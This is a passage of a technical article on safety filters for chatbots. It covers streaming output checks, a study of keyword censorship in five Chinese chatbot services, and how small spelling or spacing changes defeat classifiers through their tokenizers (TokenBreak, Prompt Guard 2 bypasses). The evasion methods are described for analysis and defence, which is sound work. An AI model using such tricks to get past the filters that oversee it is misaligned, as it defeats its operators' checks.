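An operator can avoid this by limiting the gap. The expression `banana.{0,20}split` allows at most 20 characters between the words, so a match has at most 6 + 20 + 5 = 31 characters, and the filter only needs to carry over 30. But anyone who knows the limit can easily evade the filter by putting more than 20 characters between the words.

Semantic classifiers have no maximum match length, because a sentence can change the meaning of one several paragraphs earlier. Services that use them have to choose how much text to check at once. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, holding back 200 tokens delays the start of the answer by four seconds, plus the time the check takes.

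### What three products do

The documentation of three widely used products shows different choices. All three can either check text before the user receives it or afterwards.

| Product | Default | Alternative | What the user may receive if checking comes second |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | sends a chunk, then checks it | checks first | a full chunk, 200 tokens by default |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | checks first | sends at once and checks in the background | everything sent before the scan finishes |
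| Azure OpenAI | checks first | sends at once and checks in the background | about 1,000 characters |

NeMo Guardrails adds checks, called rails, to chatbots. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, it checks streamed output 200 tokens at a time and carries over 50 from the previous chunk. In English, 50 tokens are roughly 200 characters, far more than enough to cover any ordinary entry on a word list. That may still be too little for a classifier if the meaning depends on earlier text.

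By default, NeMo Guardrails sends each chunk before checking it, so the user can receive up to 200 tokens of forbidden text before the stream stops. With the safer setting, the user never receives a blocked chunk. NVIDIA suggests chunks of 300 tokens with 75 carried over for this setting, and chunks of 50 with 20 carried over for applications where speed matters most. Smaller chunks reduce the amount of forbidden text that can reach the user but require more checks.

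Amazon's service defaults to the safer order, holding one or more chunks and scanning them before releasing them, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. In the faster mode, it sends each chunk immediately and blocks later ones once a scan finds a problem. The faster mode does not support masking of sensitive information such as personal details, presumably because the user has already received it.

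Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service also checks output before displaying it by default. For the alternative mode, Microsoft promises in *Content streaming* to send a warning within about 1,000 characters of the forbidden content, and advises developers to remove any text already displayed. In one example, a user requests the lyrics of "Hey Jude", the song begins to appear word by word, and the signal that stops the stream covers almost 1,000 characters. When Microsoft (2023) announced this mode, only approved customers could use it because harmful text might get through. Now any customer can turn it on.

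Checking text first does not protect anyone if the check fails to run. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering". The service adds an error message to the response, which the developer's program has to look for. Ptacek and Newsham criticized this fail-open design in 1998. Here, though, the filter sits directly in the path of the text, so the operator could choose a fail-closed design, which would withhold answers whenever the filter had a fault.

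### Classifiers that judge text as it is generated

Most guardrail models read a finished text, so they have to start over with every chunk when run on a stream. Since 2025, researchers have published several classifiers that classify the text after each token and keep what they have already computed, much like the matcher that keeps its state. Anthropic's output classifier also works token by token.

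Such a classifier has to learn where an answer becomes harmful, but ordinary training data label only whole answers. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) introduced a set of about 29,000 requests and answers with a label for every token, and used it to train a monitor that stops harmful answers midway. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which classifies each token as safe, unsafe or controversial. To find automatically where an answer became harmful, its developers cut harmful answers off at different places, had a model continue them, and looked for the earliest place from which most continuations were unsafe.

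A classifier that judges an unfinished answer can make two errors beyond the usual false positives and false negatives. It can stop an answer that would have stayed harmless, or recognize a harmful one only after the user has read the harmful part. For example, an answer that starts by listing what a chemical procedure requires may become a textbook overview, a refusal or a set of instructions. According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming classifiers tend to block sensitive but harmless answers and protect less well against deliberate attacks because they lack the later text.

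A long answer also gives the classifier many chances to raise a false alarm. In the usual scoring, which *NExT-Guard* (2026) follows, an answer counts as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any point. If it wrongly triggered on one harmless token in 10,000, independently each time, it would stop 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or nearly 10 percent, of harmless 1,000-token answers. Real false alarms tend to cluster, which lowers the figure, but a streaming classifier still needs a very low false-alarm rate per token.

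*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) handles this with its stopping rule. At each token, a classifier estimates the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. It stops the answer if that probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two tokens in a row. A single lower threshold would stop answers over isolated spikes. A rule that required a long run of high scores would never stop a harmful answer of two or three words, and this failure would barely affect average scores because most test sets contain few answers that short.

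The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 had a more basic fault in that it largely judged the question instead of the answer. Its developers tested it on pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one unsafe, and it got only 13.9 percent of the pairs right. In its training data, 98 percent of the unsafe answers were unsafe from the first token, so it could do well without using the later tokens. A classifier like this gives little protection against harmful answers to harmless-looking questions, which are the main reason to check answers.

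The developers then trained it on another 106,043 answers. About half were unsafe, and half of those turned harmful only partway through. They averaged the resulting model with the first one. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are harmful with the share of harmful answers flagged, rose from 72.8 to 83.6 out of 100 on six English benchmarks. False positives fell by 38 percent. The best streaming version of Qwen3Guard scored 81.0. Lenin and colleagues' model also matched the strongest classifiers that read the complete answer, at a fifth to a tenth of their size.

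Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. HaloGuard 2.0 needed 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer, with 64 answers running at once on one high-end graphics processor. That adds up to less than a fifth of a second for a 500-token answer.

Other designs try to reduce how much harmful text users see before the filter decides. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a classifier to forecast from the beginning of an answer whether the rest will be harmful, so it can intervene early. This also removes the need to label the exact token where the harm starts. The paper reports better detection than a strong classifier that looks for that boundary, but stopping answers based on a forecast also cuts off some text that would have been harmless.

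*SentGuard* (2026) checks each sentence before releasing it, while the model continues to write the next one. Its developers argue that single tokens carry too little meaning and lead to unstable verdicts and frequent false positives. At 50 tokens a second, a 25-token sentence delays the text by half a second plus the time for the check, whereas a 200-token chunk takes four seconds to fill. Splitting the text at the ends of sentences also keeps "banana" whole. A secret spread over several sentences, as in the SaTML contest, would still get through unless the classifier also considered the earlier sentences.

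## Keyword filters in five Chinese chatbots

When a Chinese chatbot withdraws an answer halfway through, the reason is often political. Chinese law makes chatbot companies responsible for keeping certain subjects out of the answers, and several of them had filtered search results or chat messages for years before they released a chatbot. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues worked out where five services place their filters. The services are Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao (from TikTok's parent company ByteDance), Kimi (from the startup Moonshot AI) and Qwen (from Alibaba). They presented the study at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026.

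### Reading the traffic

The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to compile 80 potentially sensitive questions, such as "Who is the leader of China?" and "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" They wrote each one in English, Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), for a total of 240 questions. Between March 9 and 16, 2025, a program submitted every question to each service five times, with web search turned on. It opened a new chat each time so that earlier messages could not affect the result, and saved whatever appeared on the screen.

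The researchers also recorded and decrypted the traffic between their browser and each server, because the screen alone doesn't show what happened. On DeepSeek, for example, a blocked question, a withdrawn answer and a refusal by the model can look alike.

### Question, search and answer

The traffic showed blocking at three points. The first is an input filter, which checks the question before the service searches the web or writes anything. All five services had one, although Baidu-Chat's acted only once in the test.

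Blocking can also happen before or after a chatbot returns web search results. Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped after announcing what it would search for but before returning any results. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes stopped after sending the search results to the browser but before starting the answer.

All five services also had an output filter, which checks the answer while the service streams it. Kimi sometimes streamed chunks shorter than a word, such as "Op" and "ium" for "Opium", so a filter searching for words would have to carry text over from one chunk to the next.

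When DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen blocked text, the server sent an error that mentioned a content filter or a failed data inspection. Qwen's error also showed whether the input or the output was blocked. Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no such error, so the researchers had to infer blocks from several signs combined. At Baidu-Chat, for example, they counted an input block if a pop-up suggested changing the subject and neither a search nor an answer had begun.

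When the model itself refuses, it gives an ordinary short answer and no error. The researchers found 57 of these refusals and did not count them as blocks. The refusals were unpredictable, and a question refused at least once was refused in only three of its five runs on average. Qwen's answers also varied when the researchers asked in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, was dismissed. In one run it replied that he had not been dismissed, and in the other four it cited the official report of his dismissal. Ablove and colleagues argue that companies with strict legal duties add filters because training a model to avoid a subject is too unreliable.

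A test of DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek's service was using in March 2025, also suggests that the filter did much of the blocking. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that the model refused only 0.5 percent of 10,030 sensitive prompts and answered another 12.9 percent with a stock response that was favorable to China and did not address the question. These figures can't be compared directly with those for the service because the questions were different.

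### What each service blocked

The table shows how many questions each service blocked in at least one of the five runs.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified (of 80) | Traditional (of 80) | Total (of 240) | Most common place of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | answer (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | answer (62%) |
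| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | question (74%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | question (89%) |

Counting a question as blocked if it was blocked even once makes an inconsistent filter look stricter than it is. Baidu-Chat blocked 78 percent of the questions at least once, but it blocked 504 of 1,200 runs, or 42 percent. DeepSeek blocked 37 percent of the questions at least once and 19 percent of runs.

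These numbers are not error rates, because the companies don't publish what they mean to block and the researchers included questions they expected some services to answer. A low total also doesn't prove that a service is open about politics. Doubao's filters blocked very little, but its model could still refuse to answer or give the official version.

Completing a web search was linked to more blocking at DeepSeek and less at Baidu-Chat. Of the questions that passed its input filter, DeepSeek answered 88 percent when it skipped the search and 22 percent when it completed one. Search results may have introduced forbidden terms into the answers, or DeepSeek may have searched mainly when a question was sensitive. Baidu-Chat answered 65 percent of the time after completing a search, but 2 percent of the time when it announced a search and then abandoned it.

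### Answers that had already arrived

All five services sent part or all of an answer to the user's machine before blocking it. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, its server sent a complete two-sentence answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen ended up showing only a content security warning. Blocked answers from DeepSeek and Qwen were on average nearly as long as complete ones. Kimi usually stopped earlier. Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer but displayed only the beginning, sometimes just a word or two.

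Search results leaked in the same way. If a service blocked after the search, the browser had already received the links. Kimi sent an average of 27 links per question. Of the 33 websites that appeared most often across the services, seven are inaccessible from mainland China, including Wikipedia and the New York Times.

A company could prevent these leaks by checking the text before sending it, as Amazon and Microsoft do by default, but its users would wait longer for answers. In their conference talk, Ablove and colleagues blamed the leaks on the pressure to compete globally and warned that they might not last.

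### Fixed rules and varying answers

The input filters were almost perfectly consistent. Qwen's blocked the same 33 questions in all five runs. The output filters were much less consistent. If each question is counted separately for each service, they blocked answers to 349 questions at least once, but to only 29 of those in all five runs.

Both results can come from the same kind of rule. An input filter receives the same text in every run, so a fixed rule either always blocks it or never does. An output filter receives the model's answer, which varies between runs because models generate text partly at random, so even a fixed rule can look erratic. Suppose a rule blocks every answer that contains a certain name, and the model uses the name in half of its answers. The rule will block at least one of five answers 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), but all five only 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵).

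The questions whose answers were blocked most consistently fit this explanation. DeepSeek blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of five runs for each of the three written forms, and a correct answer almost has to include the name Xi Jinping.

The input filters gave the same verdicts in every run, so they probably weren't LLM judges that decide partly at random, which would have let some borderline questions through in some runs. They could still have been trained classifiers rather than keyword lists, because a classifier with a fixed threshold also gives the same text the same verdict every time.

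A further experiment gives better evidence that the filters match keywords. The researchers extracted the names and other sensitive terms from each blocked question and sent them to the service in every combination. For each question that an input filter had blocked, at least one combination triggered the filter by itself. The same was true of questions that Baidu-Chat blocked before the search. A semantic classifier might also react to a bare pair of sensitive terms, but would be unlikely to do so for every question. When the researchers altered the wording, every question that an input or output filter had blocked got through.

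Earlier researchers had found combination rules in the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Requiring two terms reduces false alarms. For example, a rule that needs both "banana" and "split" doesn't flag recipes for banana bread. The filter for biology documents also required two listed terms before it flagged anything.

### The same question in three written forms

The input filters of Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked exactly the same questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. These three services and Kimi had two blocked questions in common in both Chinese scripts. One was about Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the other was about the meaning of "May 35th", a coded way of writing June 4, the date of the crackdown there. A keyword list can therefore include coded words once somebody has noticed them.

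A pattern filter that lists a word only in Simplified Chinese can miss it in Traditional Chinese. The character for "country", for example, is 国 (code point 22269) in Simplified and 國 (code point 22283) in Traditional. Unicode normalization doesn't turn one into the other, so the filter needs either both spellings on its list or a program that converts between the scripts. Kimi's input filter blocked the question about China's leader in Simplified but not in Traditional Chinese, as it would if its list lacked the Traditional spelling.

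An English keyword list has to be compiled separately and can end up stricter than the Chinese one. Qwen's input filter blocked more questions in English than any other service's did. The blocked questions included two of the three about disputed territories, although Qwen usually answered both in full in either Chinese script. If the filter had matched meaning rather than keywords, translation should have made less difference, though trained classifiers can also perform unevenly across languages.

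*Controlling information in the age of AI* tested DeepSeek, Qwen and Baidu's Ernie with more than 100 prompts and found almost the same results in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin, which seems to contradict this. But it counted refusals together with answers that followed the government's line, whereas Ablove and colleagues counted only blocks by a filter. A service may block a question in one language and give the official answer in another, which leaves users equally uninformed in both.

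### Why the companies keep lists

China's rules for generative AI require services to "uphold the core socialist values" and not to generate content that may harm national security. Providers must file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and describe how they monitor security and would respond to an emergency. In July 2023, authorities reportedly ordered two websites to stop offering generative AI because they had not met the legal requirements. Older laws also apply. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and 2020 rules for online content, which require filtering and penalize companies that don't comply.

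The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025. Under it, providers are to use keywords, classification models and other means to check what users type. Its reference method for safety assessments describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly. The library should contain at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks, including subversion, separatism and pornography, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

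The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions lists the standard as recommended, not mandatory. But its introduction says it supports the filing and registration of AI services, so a provider has good reason to follow it. Keywords also suit this kind of supervision because a provider can add one on the day a subject becomes sensitive and show an inspector that it is on the list. Retraining a model takes longer, and the result is harder to demonstrate.

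The standard also limits overblocking. In the assessment, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and at most 5 percent of a sample that it ought to answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system, culture and history, so blocking a question about who leads the country is probably a false alarm even from the government's point of view.

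Providers still have an incentive to block too much. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that providers face a legal risk when they let forbidden content through, and a smaller risk or none when they block harmless content. If so, a broad rule exposes them to less legal risk than a precise one.

The standard also requires providers to suspend service to users who repeatedly enter prohibited text. This limits an adaptive attacker's attempts and discourages people who are merely curious from asking again.

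### Whether such a filter should exist

An altered question that gets past these chatbots' filters gives the user political information, much of it true and freely available in other countries, whereas a successful disguise in the phishing campaign exposed people to fraud. How well a filter works is a technical question with the same answer for a censor and a reader, but error rates can't settle the political question of whether anyone should run it. False negative and false positive rates are measured against the operator's rules, so blocking a question about the Tiananmen crackdown counts as correct if those rules forbid it.

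Even with an attack success rate of 100 percent, the filters may still serve the government's purpose. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research on Chinese censorship which found that making information harder to get deters many people, even when determined users can get around the obstacle. The researchers who defeated these filters worked through each question with a list of terms and the help of experts. Most users who see "Let's talk about something else" presumably change the subject.

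The filters also affect people outside China. Ablove and colleagues ran their main test from the United States. In February 2025, they had tried the services from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and the services consistently blocked questions there too.

### Tests since March 2025

The services changed during the study. Baidu-Chat, for example, began offering DeepSeek's models. Ablove and colleagues call their results a snapshot, and all five companies have since released newer models. Later, narrower tests show that filters outside the models were still running in 2026.

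The clearest evidence comes from *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026), which asked 20 models purely financial questions and supplied excerpts from annual reports with each one. Moonshot AI's own interface to Kimi K2.6 rejected 20 of the questions as "high risk". The same requests all received answers when sent to the same model through another company's connection, so the filter was part of Moonshot's interface, not the model.

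The excerpts, rather than the questions, seem to have triggered most of these blocks. Three DeepSeek models rejected the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The interfaces of Kimi and GLM 5, another Chinese model, rejected questions about the clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions that protests in Hong Kong disrupted business. Six of Kimi's 20 rejections concerned Nintendo, whose report contains nothing political that could explain them.

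Such false alarms are rare. Spörer's final data contain 18 rejections in 23,736 attempts with Chinese models, or less than 0.1 percent. Fifteen came from the three DeepSeek models and three from GLM 5. The count excludes Kimi's 20 rejections because Spörer kept the answers from the other connection. But the rejections are concentrated on a few companies, so an analyst who covers Kweichow Moutai could find the service useless for that company. No model from outside China rejected any question.

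DeepSeek also still withdraws text after users have seen it. On November 17, 2026, a tester for AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) asked it in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. DeepSeek displayed its reasoning as it worked, found 29 search results, opened five pages and began to summarize them. An apology then replaced all of this text. The tester put six questions to nine models in two languages on a single night and saw text vanish twice, so the test shows that withdrawals still happen but not how often.

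Filters may account for a shrinking share of the political control over Chinese chatbots. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of political questions to current models and found that DeepSeek's latest model still refuses often, while other recent Chinese models rarely refuse and often endorse the government's position instead. Liu and colleagues also found a difference between languages. When Chinese-made models decline a political request in Chinese, they are more likely to deflect it than to refuse openly.

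A count of blocked questions, like the one from March 2025, does not detect answers of this kind. They also reach more people, because a tendency trained into a model is in every downloaded copy, while a company's filter affects only users of its own service.

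## Tokenizers, and classifiers that depend on them

A keyword filter like those in the Chinese chatbots misses a question once its listed terms are removed. Some trained classifiers also fail when one letter changes, even though they have no list and can take the whole sentence into account. They fail because they process text as tokens rather than letters.

Each token in a tokenizer's vocabulary has a number, which the classifier uses to look up an embedding, a set of values it learned in training. Suppose a spam classifier learned from thousands of loan advertisements in which "funding" was a single token, so that this token now counts strongly toward a verdict of spam. If a misspelling makes the tokenizer split the word into three fragments, the classifier looks up three other embeddings, which it learned mostly from unrelated words, and may lose its best evidence that the message is spam.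 An invisible tag character inside the word can have the same effect.

### Three ways to cut up a word

How badly a misspelling breaks up a word depends on the tokenizer. The three common types all keep frequent words whole and cut rare ones into pieces. A vocabulary of eight pieces is enough to show how they differ: a, b, n, ab, an, ana, ban and banana. The misspelling is "abanana", which is "a banana" without the space.

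Byte-pair encoding, or BPE, began as a data compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it for translation programs, which could then handle only 30,000 to 50,000 different words. BPE starts with single characters, finds the two pieces that most often appear side by side in a large body of text, and merges them into a new piece. It repeats this as many times as the developer chooses. To process a new word, it splits the word into characters and applies the same merges in the order it learned them. The table assumes it has learned five merges.

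| Merge | Clean spelling | Altered spelling |
|---|---|---|
| start | b, a, n, a, n, a | a, b, a, n, a, n, a |
| 1: a + n | b, an, an, a | a, b, an, an, a |
| 2: an + a | b, an, ana | a, b, an, ana |
| 3: a + b | b, an, ana | ab, an, ana |
| 4: b + an | ban, ana | ab, an, ana |
| 5: ban + ana | banana | ab, an, ana |

In the altered spelling, the third merge joins the "b" to the extra "a". This leaves no separate "b" for the fourth merge, so the token "banana" never forms.

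WordPiece is the tokenizer of BERT, a 2018 Google language model on which developers have built many classifiers. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it splits a word. It takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, removes it, and repeats with what remains. With an example vocabulary of eight pieces, "banana" stays whole because it is itself a piece, but "abanana" splits into "ab", "ana", "n" and "a" because the vocabulary has no "aba" or "na". (Real WordPiece vocabularies also mark the pieces that occur inside a word, which the example ignores.) If any part of a word matches no piece, WordPiece replaces the entire word with a single "unknown" token. With the example vocabulary this would happen to "b4nana", and the classifier couldn't tell it from any other unknown word.

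Unigram, which Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, proposed, compares whole segmentations. Each piece has a probability, and the probabilities of all the pieces add up to 1. Unigram treats the pieces as independent, so the probability of a segmentation into m pieces is a product:

P = p(piece 1) × p(piece 2) × … × p(piece m)

The tokenizer chooses the segmentation whose token probabilities have the highest product. Suppose the probabilities are 0.20 for a, 0.10 for b, 0.15 for n, 0.05 for ab, 0.20 for an, 0.10 for ana, 0.05 for ban and 0.15 for banana.

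| Text | Segmentation | Calculation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| banana | banana | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| banana | ban, ana | 0.05 × 0.10 | 0.005 |
| abanana | a, banana | 0.20 × 0.15 | 0.03 |
| abanana | ab, an, ana | 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 | 0.001 |
| abanana | ab, ana, n, a | 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.00015 |

Unigram keeps "banana" whole in both spellings. For "abanana", its segmentation is 30 times as probable as BPE's and 200 times as probable as WordPiece's. A segmentation's probability is the product of its pieces' probabilities, which are all below 1, so segmentations with fewer pieces are usually more probable. In an example from Hugging Face's *Unigram tokenization*, splitting "pug" into two pieces is about six times as probable as splitting it into three letters. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of pieces, and the standard Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable segmentation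 without trying every possible one.

This advantage depends on where the word is changed. The common misspelling "bannana" puts an extra letter inside "banana", so no tokenizer can keep the original word whole. With this vocabulary, all three tokenizers produce "ban", "n" and "ana".

### TokenBreak

A finding published in June 2025 by the AI security company HiddenLayer fits this difference. In *The TokenBreak Attack*, Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) reported that small spelling changes to certain words made many classifiers approve text that they blocked in plain form. The classifiers came from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and were meant to detect prompt injection, toxic language or spam. The models that resisted the attack all used a Unigram tokenizer.

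A model's family largely determines its tokenizer. BERT and its smaller version, DistilBERT, use WordPiece, while RoBERTa, a later relative, uses BPE. HiddenLayer found all three families vulnerable, and the DistilBERT models failed every time. DeBERTa-v2 and DeBERTa-v3 use Unigram and were not affected. Evans and colleagues could therefore predict from the family alone whether the change would work, and an attacker who knows which model a service uses can do the same.

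As a fix, they propose choosing a classifier with a Unigram tokenizer. HiddenLayer has also described a defense that operators can add as an extra layer. The company has a commercial interest, since its post ends by recommending its own product for identifying a model's family.

To check whether a language model still processes the altered text as it does the original, HiddenLayer put a BPE-based classifier in front of one and tried three prompts. The classifier caught all three in plain form and none after they were altered, while the language model responded to both forms in the same way. The model did nothing harmful, so the test showed a failure of the filter but not a successful attack on the model.

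Most language models also use BPE, so the chatbot receives fragments too. It handles them better partly because it is much larger; a small classifier may have less than a thousandth as many parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Language models are also robust to unusual segmentation, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found when it tested them on ordinary text split in ways their own tokenizers never produce, such as "cat" split into "c" and "at". The filter and the chatbot therefore interpret the same message differently, which is the interpretation conflict in MITRE's catalog.

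### What other researchers found

A Unigram tokenizer does not make a classifier safe. In *Tokenization Confusion*, Chester (2025) got Prompt Guard 2, Meta's classifier for attacks on chatbots, to label several altered attack prompts as safe, although it is a DeBERTa-family model that uses Unigram. Its tokenizer deletes spaces before splitting the text, so one token can combine the end of a word with the start of the next, just as "urban anagram" contains "banana" once the space is gone. Meta had refined the tokenization specifically to resist manipulated spacing and fragmented tokens, according to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, its description of the smaller version.

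Chester also used a tool that estimates how much each token contributes to a verdict. Prompt Guard 2's verdict on one attack prompt depended heavily on two tokens, so in that case the classifier behaved much like a short word list. Chester reports only individual examples and gives no success rate. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports a larger test, in which Prompt Guard 2 detected only 2 to 23 percent of encoded and similarly disguised prompts. Its predecessor detected more, although Prompt Guard 2 scores better on standard benchmarks.

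Neither result contradicts HiddenLayer's finding, because both used other alterations. But an adaptive attacker can use other alterations too.

Comparing existing classifiers can't isolate the effect of the tokenizer, because the models also differ in size and training data. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each, with the same design, starting values and data sources but different tokenizers. They gave the models easy questions, such as the capital of France, first in clean form and then with changes that people make in real life. The measure is the relative loss of accuracy:

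loss = (accuracy on clean text − accuracy on altered text) ÷ accuracy on clean text

The table shows the losses for six of the 14 tokenizers. Each loss is relative to the model's starting score, so a fall from 80 to 60 percent is a loss of 25 percent. The first three columns of figures are for English. In them, "noise" covers typing errors, look-alike characters and wrong spacing, and "styled letters" are Unicode's decorative variants of ordinary letters. The average covers all the tests, including those in other languages.

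| Tokenizer | Type | Spelling and grammar errors | Noise | Styled letters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | other | 8% | 10% | 51% | 17% |
| ByT5 | bytes | 4% | 14% | 53% | 22% |
| XGLM | Unigram | 10% | 12% | 11% | 22% |
| mBERT | WordPiece | 11% | 18% | 61% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | BPE | 8% | 16% | 55% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2 | BPE | 11% | 15% | 59% | 26% |

On noise, the Unigram model lost less than the WordPiece model, but the BPE models' losses ranged from 11 to 19 percent, and one of them did slightly better than Unigram. The type of tokenizer seems to matter less here than in HiddenLayer's tests, possibly because nobody chose these errors to fool a particular tokenizer. The tokenizers also differ in vocabulary size and in how they prepare the text, so even this comparison can't isolate the effect of the algorithm.

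TokenMonster, which has a small vocabulary built only from English, was the most robust. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect this is because it represents words consistently. Many tokenizers use one token for "hello" at the start of a text and another for "hello" after a space, while TokenMonster uses the same token for both. The tradeoff was lower accuracy on clean text.

### Counting characters per token

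Fragments can also serve as a warning sign. In October 2025, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, proposed a filter that computes one number for each prompt:

average characters per token = number of characters ÷ number of tokens

A BPE tokenizer has long tokens only for strings that were frequent in its training text, so it cuts disguised text into many short ones. For example, 613 characters from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech take 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so "banana" might become "edqdqd". With this cipher applied, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter flags any text whose average is below a threshold, which is 2.92 characters per token for this tokenizer.

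Zychlinski and Kainan tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets. They made five disguised copies of each, using a Caesar cipher, Base64, leetspeak, reversed text and binary code. The best thresholds for four tokenizers were between 2.69 and 2.92, and the filter sorted 99.7 to 99.9 percent of all the texts correctly. The lowest accuracy for any single disguise was 99.1 percent, for reversed text with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer.

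The paper doesn't report a false positive rate, but its accuracy figures put an upper limit on it. With Alibaba's Qwen 3 tokenizer, the filter was 99.6 percent accurate for four of the five disguises. If each comparison used equal numbers of plain and disguised prompts, the filter wrongly flagged at most 0.8 percent of the plain ones. The true rate is probably close to that limit, because identical accuracy for four very different disguises suggests that the same few plain prompts caused the errors each time. For the other tokenizers, the limit ranges from 0.4 to 1.2 percent.

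The thresholds came from the same prompts as the accuracy figures. With only one number to adjust and about 120,000 texts, this probably made little difference. A bigger concern is ordinary text unlike those prompts:

- **Short messages.** The paper reports that the filter detects disguised text only about three tokens long. But "I am ok" has seven characters, counting the spaces, and three tokens if each word is one token. Its average is 2.3, below all four thresholds.
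- **Code and numbers.** Zychlinski and Kainan report no results for program code, which is full of brackets and one-letter names. The line `x[i] = y[j];` has 12 characters, so five tokens would be enough to put it below every threshold. Some tokenizers also cut numbers into single digits, which would make a pasted column of figures look like a cipher.
- **Other languages.** Chinese and Arabic have such low averages that the filter can't distinguish plain text from disguised English. The proposed remedy is a second check with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older and mostly English model. It needs six tokens for the three characters of 你好吗 ("how are you?"), and this unusual pattern identifies the script. The check would not help a language that uses the Latin alphabet but is rare in the training text. If a tokenizer cuts the Swahili word "ndizi" in two, the average is 2.5.

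The filter could also miss a disguised phrase inside a long normal prompt, because the rest of the text keeps the average high. To catch such phrases, the paper suggests checking a window of five tokens at a time. It gives an example but no error rates. A prompt of 500 tokens contains 496 such windows, and an unusual surname or a web address in any of them might cause a false alarm.

Small spelling changes like those in TokenBreak would usually get through. If one word of the King passage took three tokens instead of one, the average would fall only from 4.8 to 4.7.

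The filter's main attraction is that it adds only a division, since a chatbot has to tokenize every prompt anyway. An older method measures perplexity, or how improbable a text is according to a language model, which requires running that model on every prompt. In the paper's comparison on three small models, perplexity alone did not clearly separate plain from disguised prompts. But a low average shows only that a text is unusual, not that it is forbidden. A programmer may have a good reason to paste Base64 into a chatbot, so a service could send flagged prompts to a decoder or a slower classifier instead of blocking them.

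### What the other remedies cost

**Switching to a different tokenizer** requires training a new classifier or choosing one from another family, because an existing classifier's embeddings are tied to its old vocabulary. The switch doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. In tests on Telugu, an Indian language with long and complex words, *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025) found that Unigram gave better overall results than BPE. But Unigram can't keep a word whole if the word itself is altered, as in "bannana".

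**Characters or bytes.** A model that reads single characters or bytes has no word tokens for an edit to break. *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), an early study of evasion in hate-speech detection, predicted that character-based models would lose little performance from added or removed spaces, because the letters remain in place. In TokSuite, the model with the byte-level ByT5 tokenizer lost the least performance from English spelling and grammar errors, but it was only average on noise and styled letters. A Cyrillic "а" consists of two bytes, both different from the Latin letter's single byte, so reading bytes does not reveal that the letters look alike.

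Splitting text into bytes also produces many more tokens. In TokSuite, 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5 but 471 gigabytes with the tokenizer of Gemma 2, so the byte-level model needed 4.7 times as many tokens for the same text. A standard language model compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons would grow about 22-fold (4.7²).

**Training on altered text.** Developers can add disguised examples to the training data, but they can't include every variant. A space can split a six-letter word such as "banana" in five places, so a comment of twenty six-letter words, each left whole or split once, has 6²⁰ (nearly 4 quadrillion) versions. The 2018 study argued that for a word-based model such training helps only if the exact altered comment turns up again.

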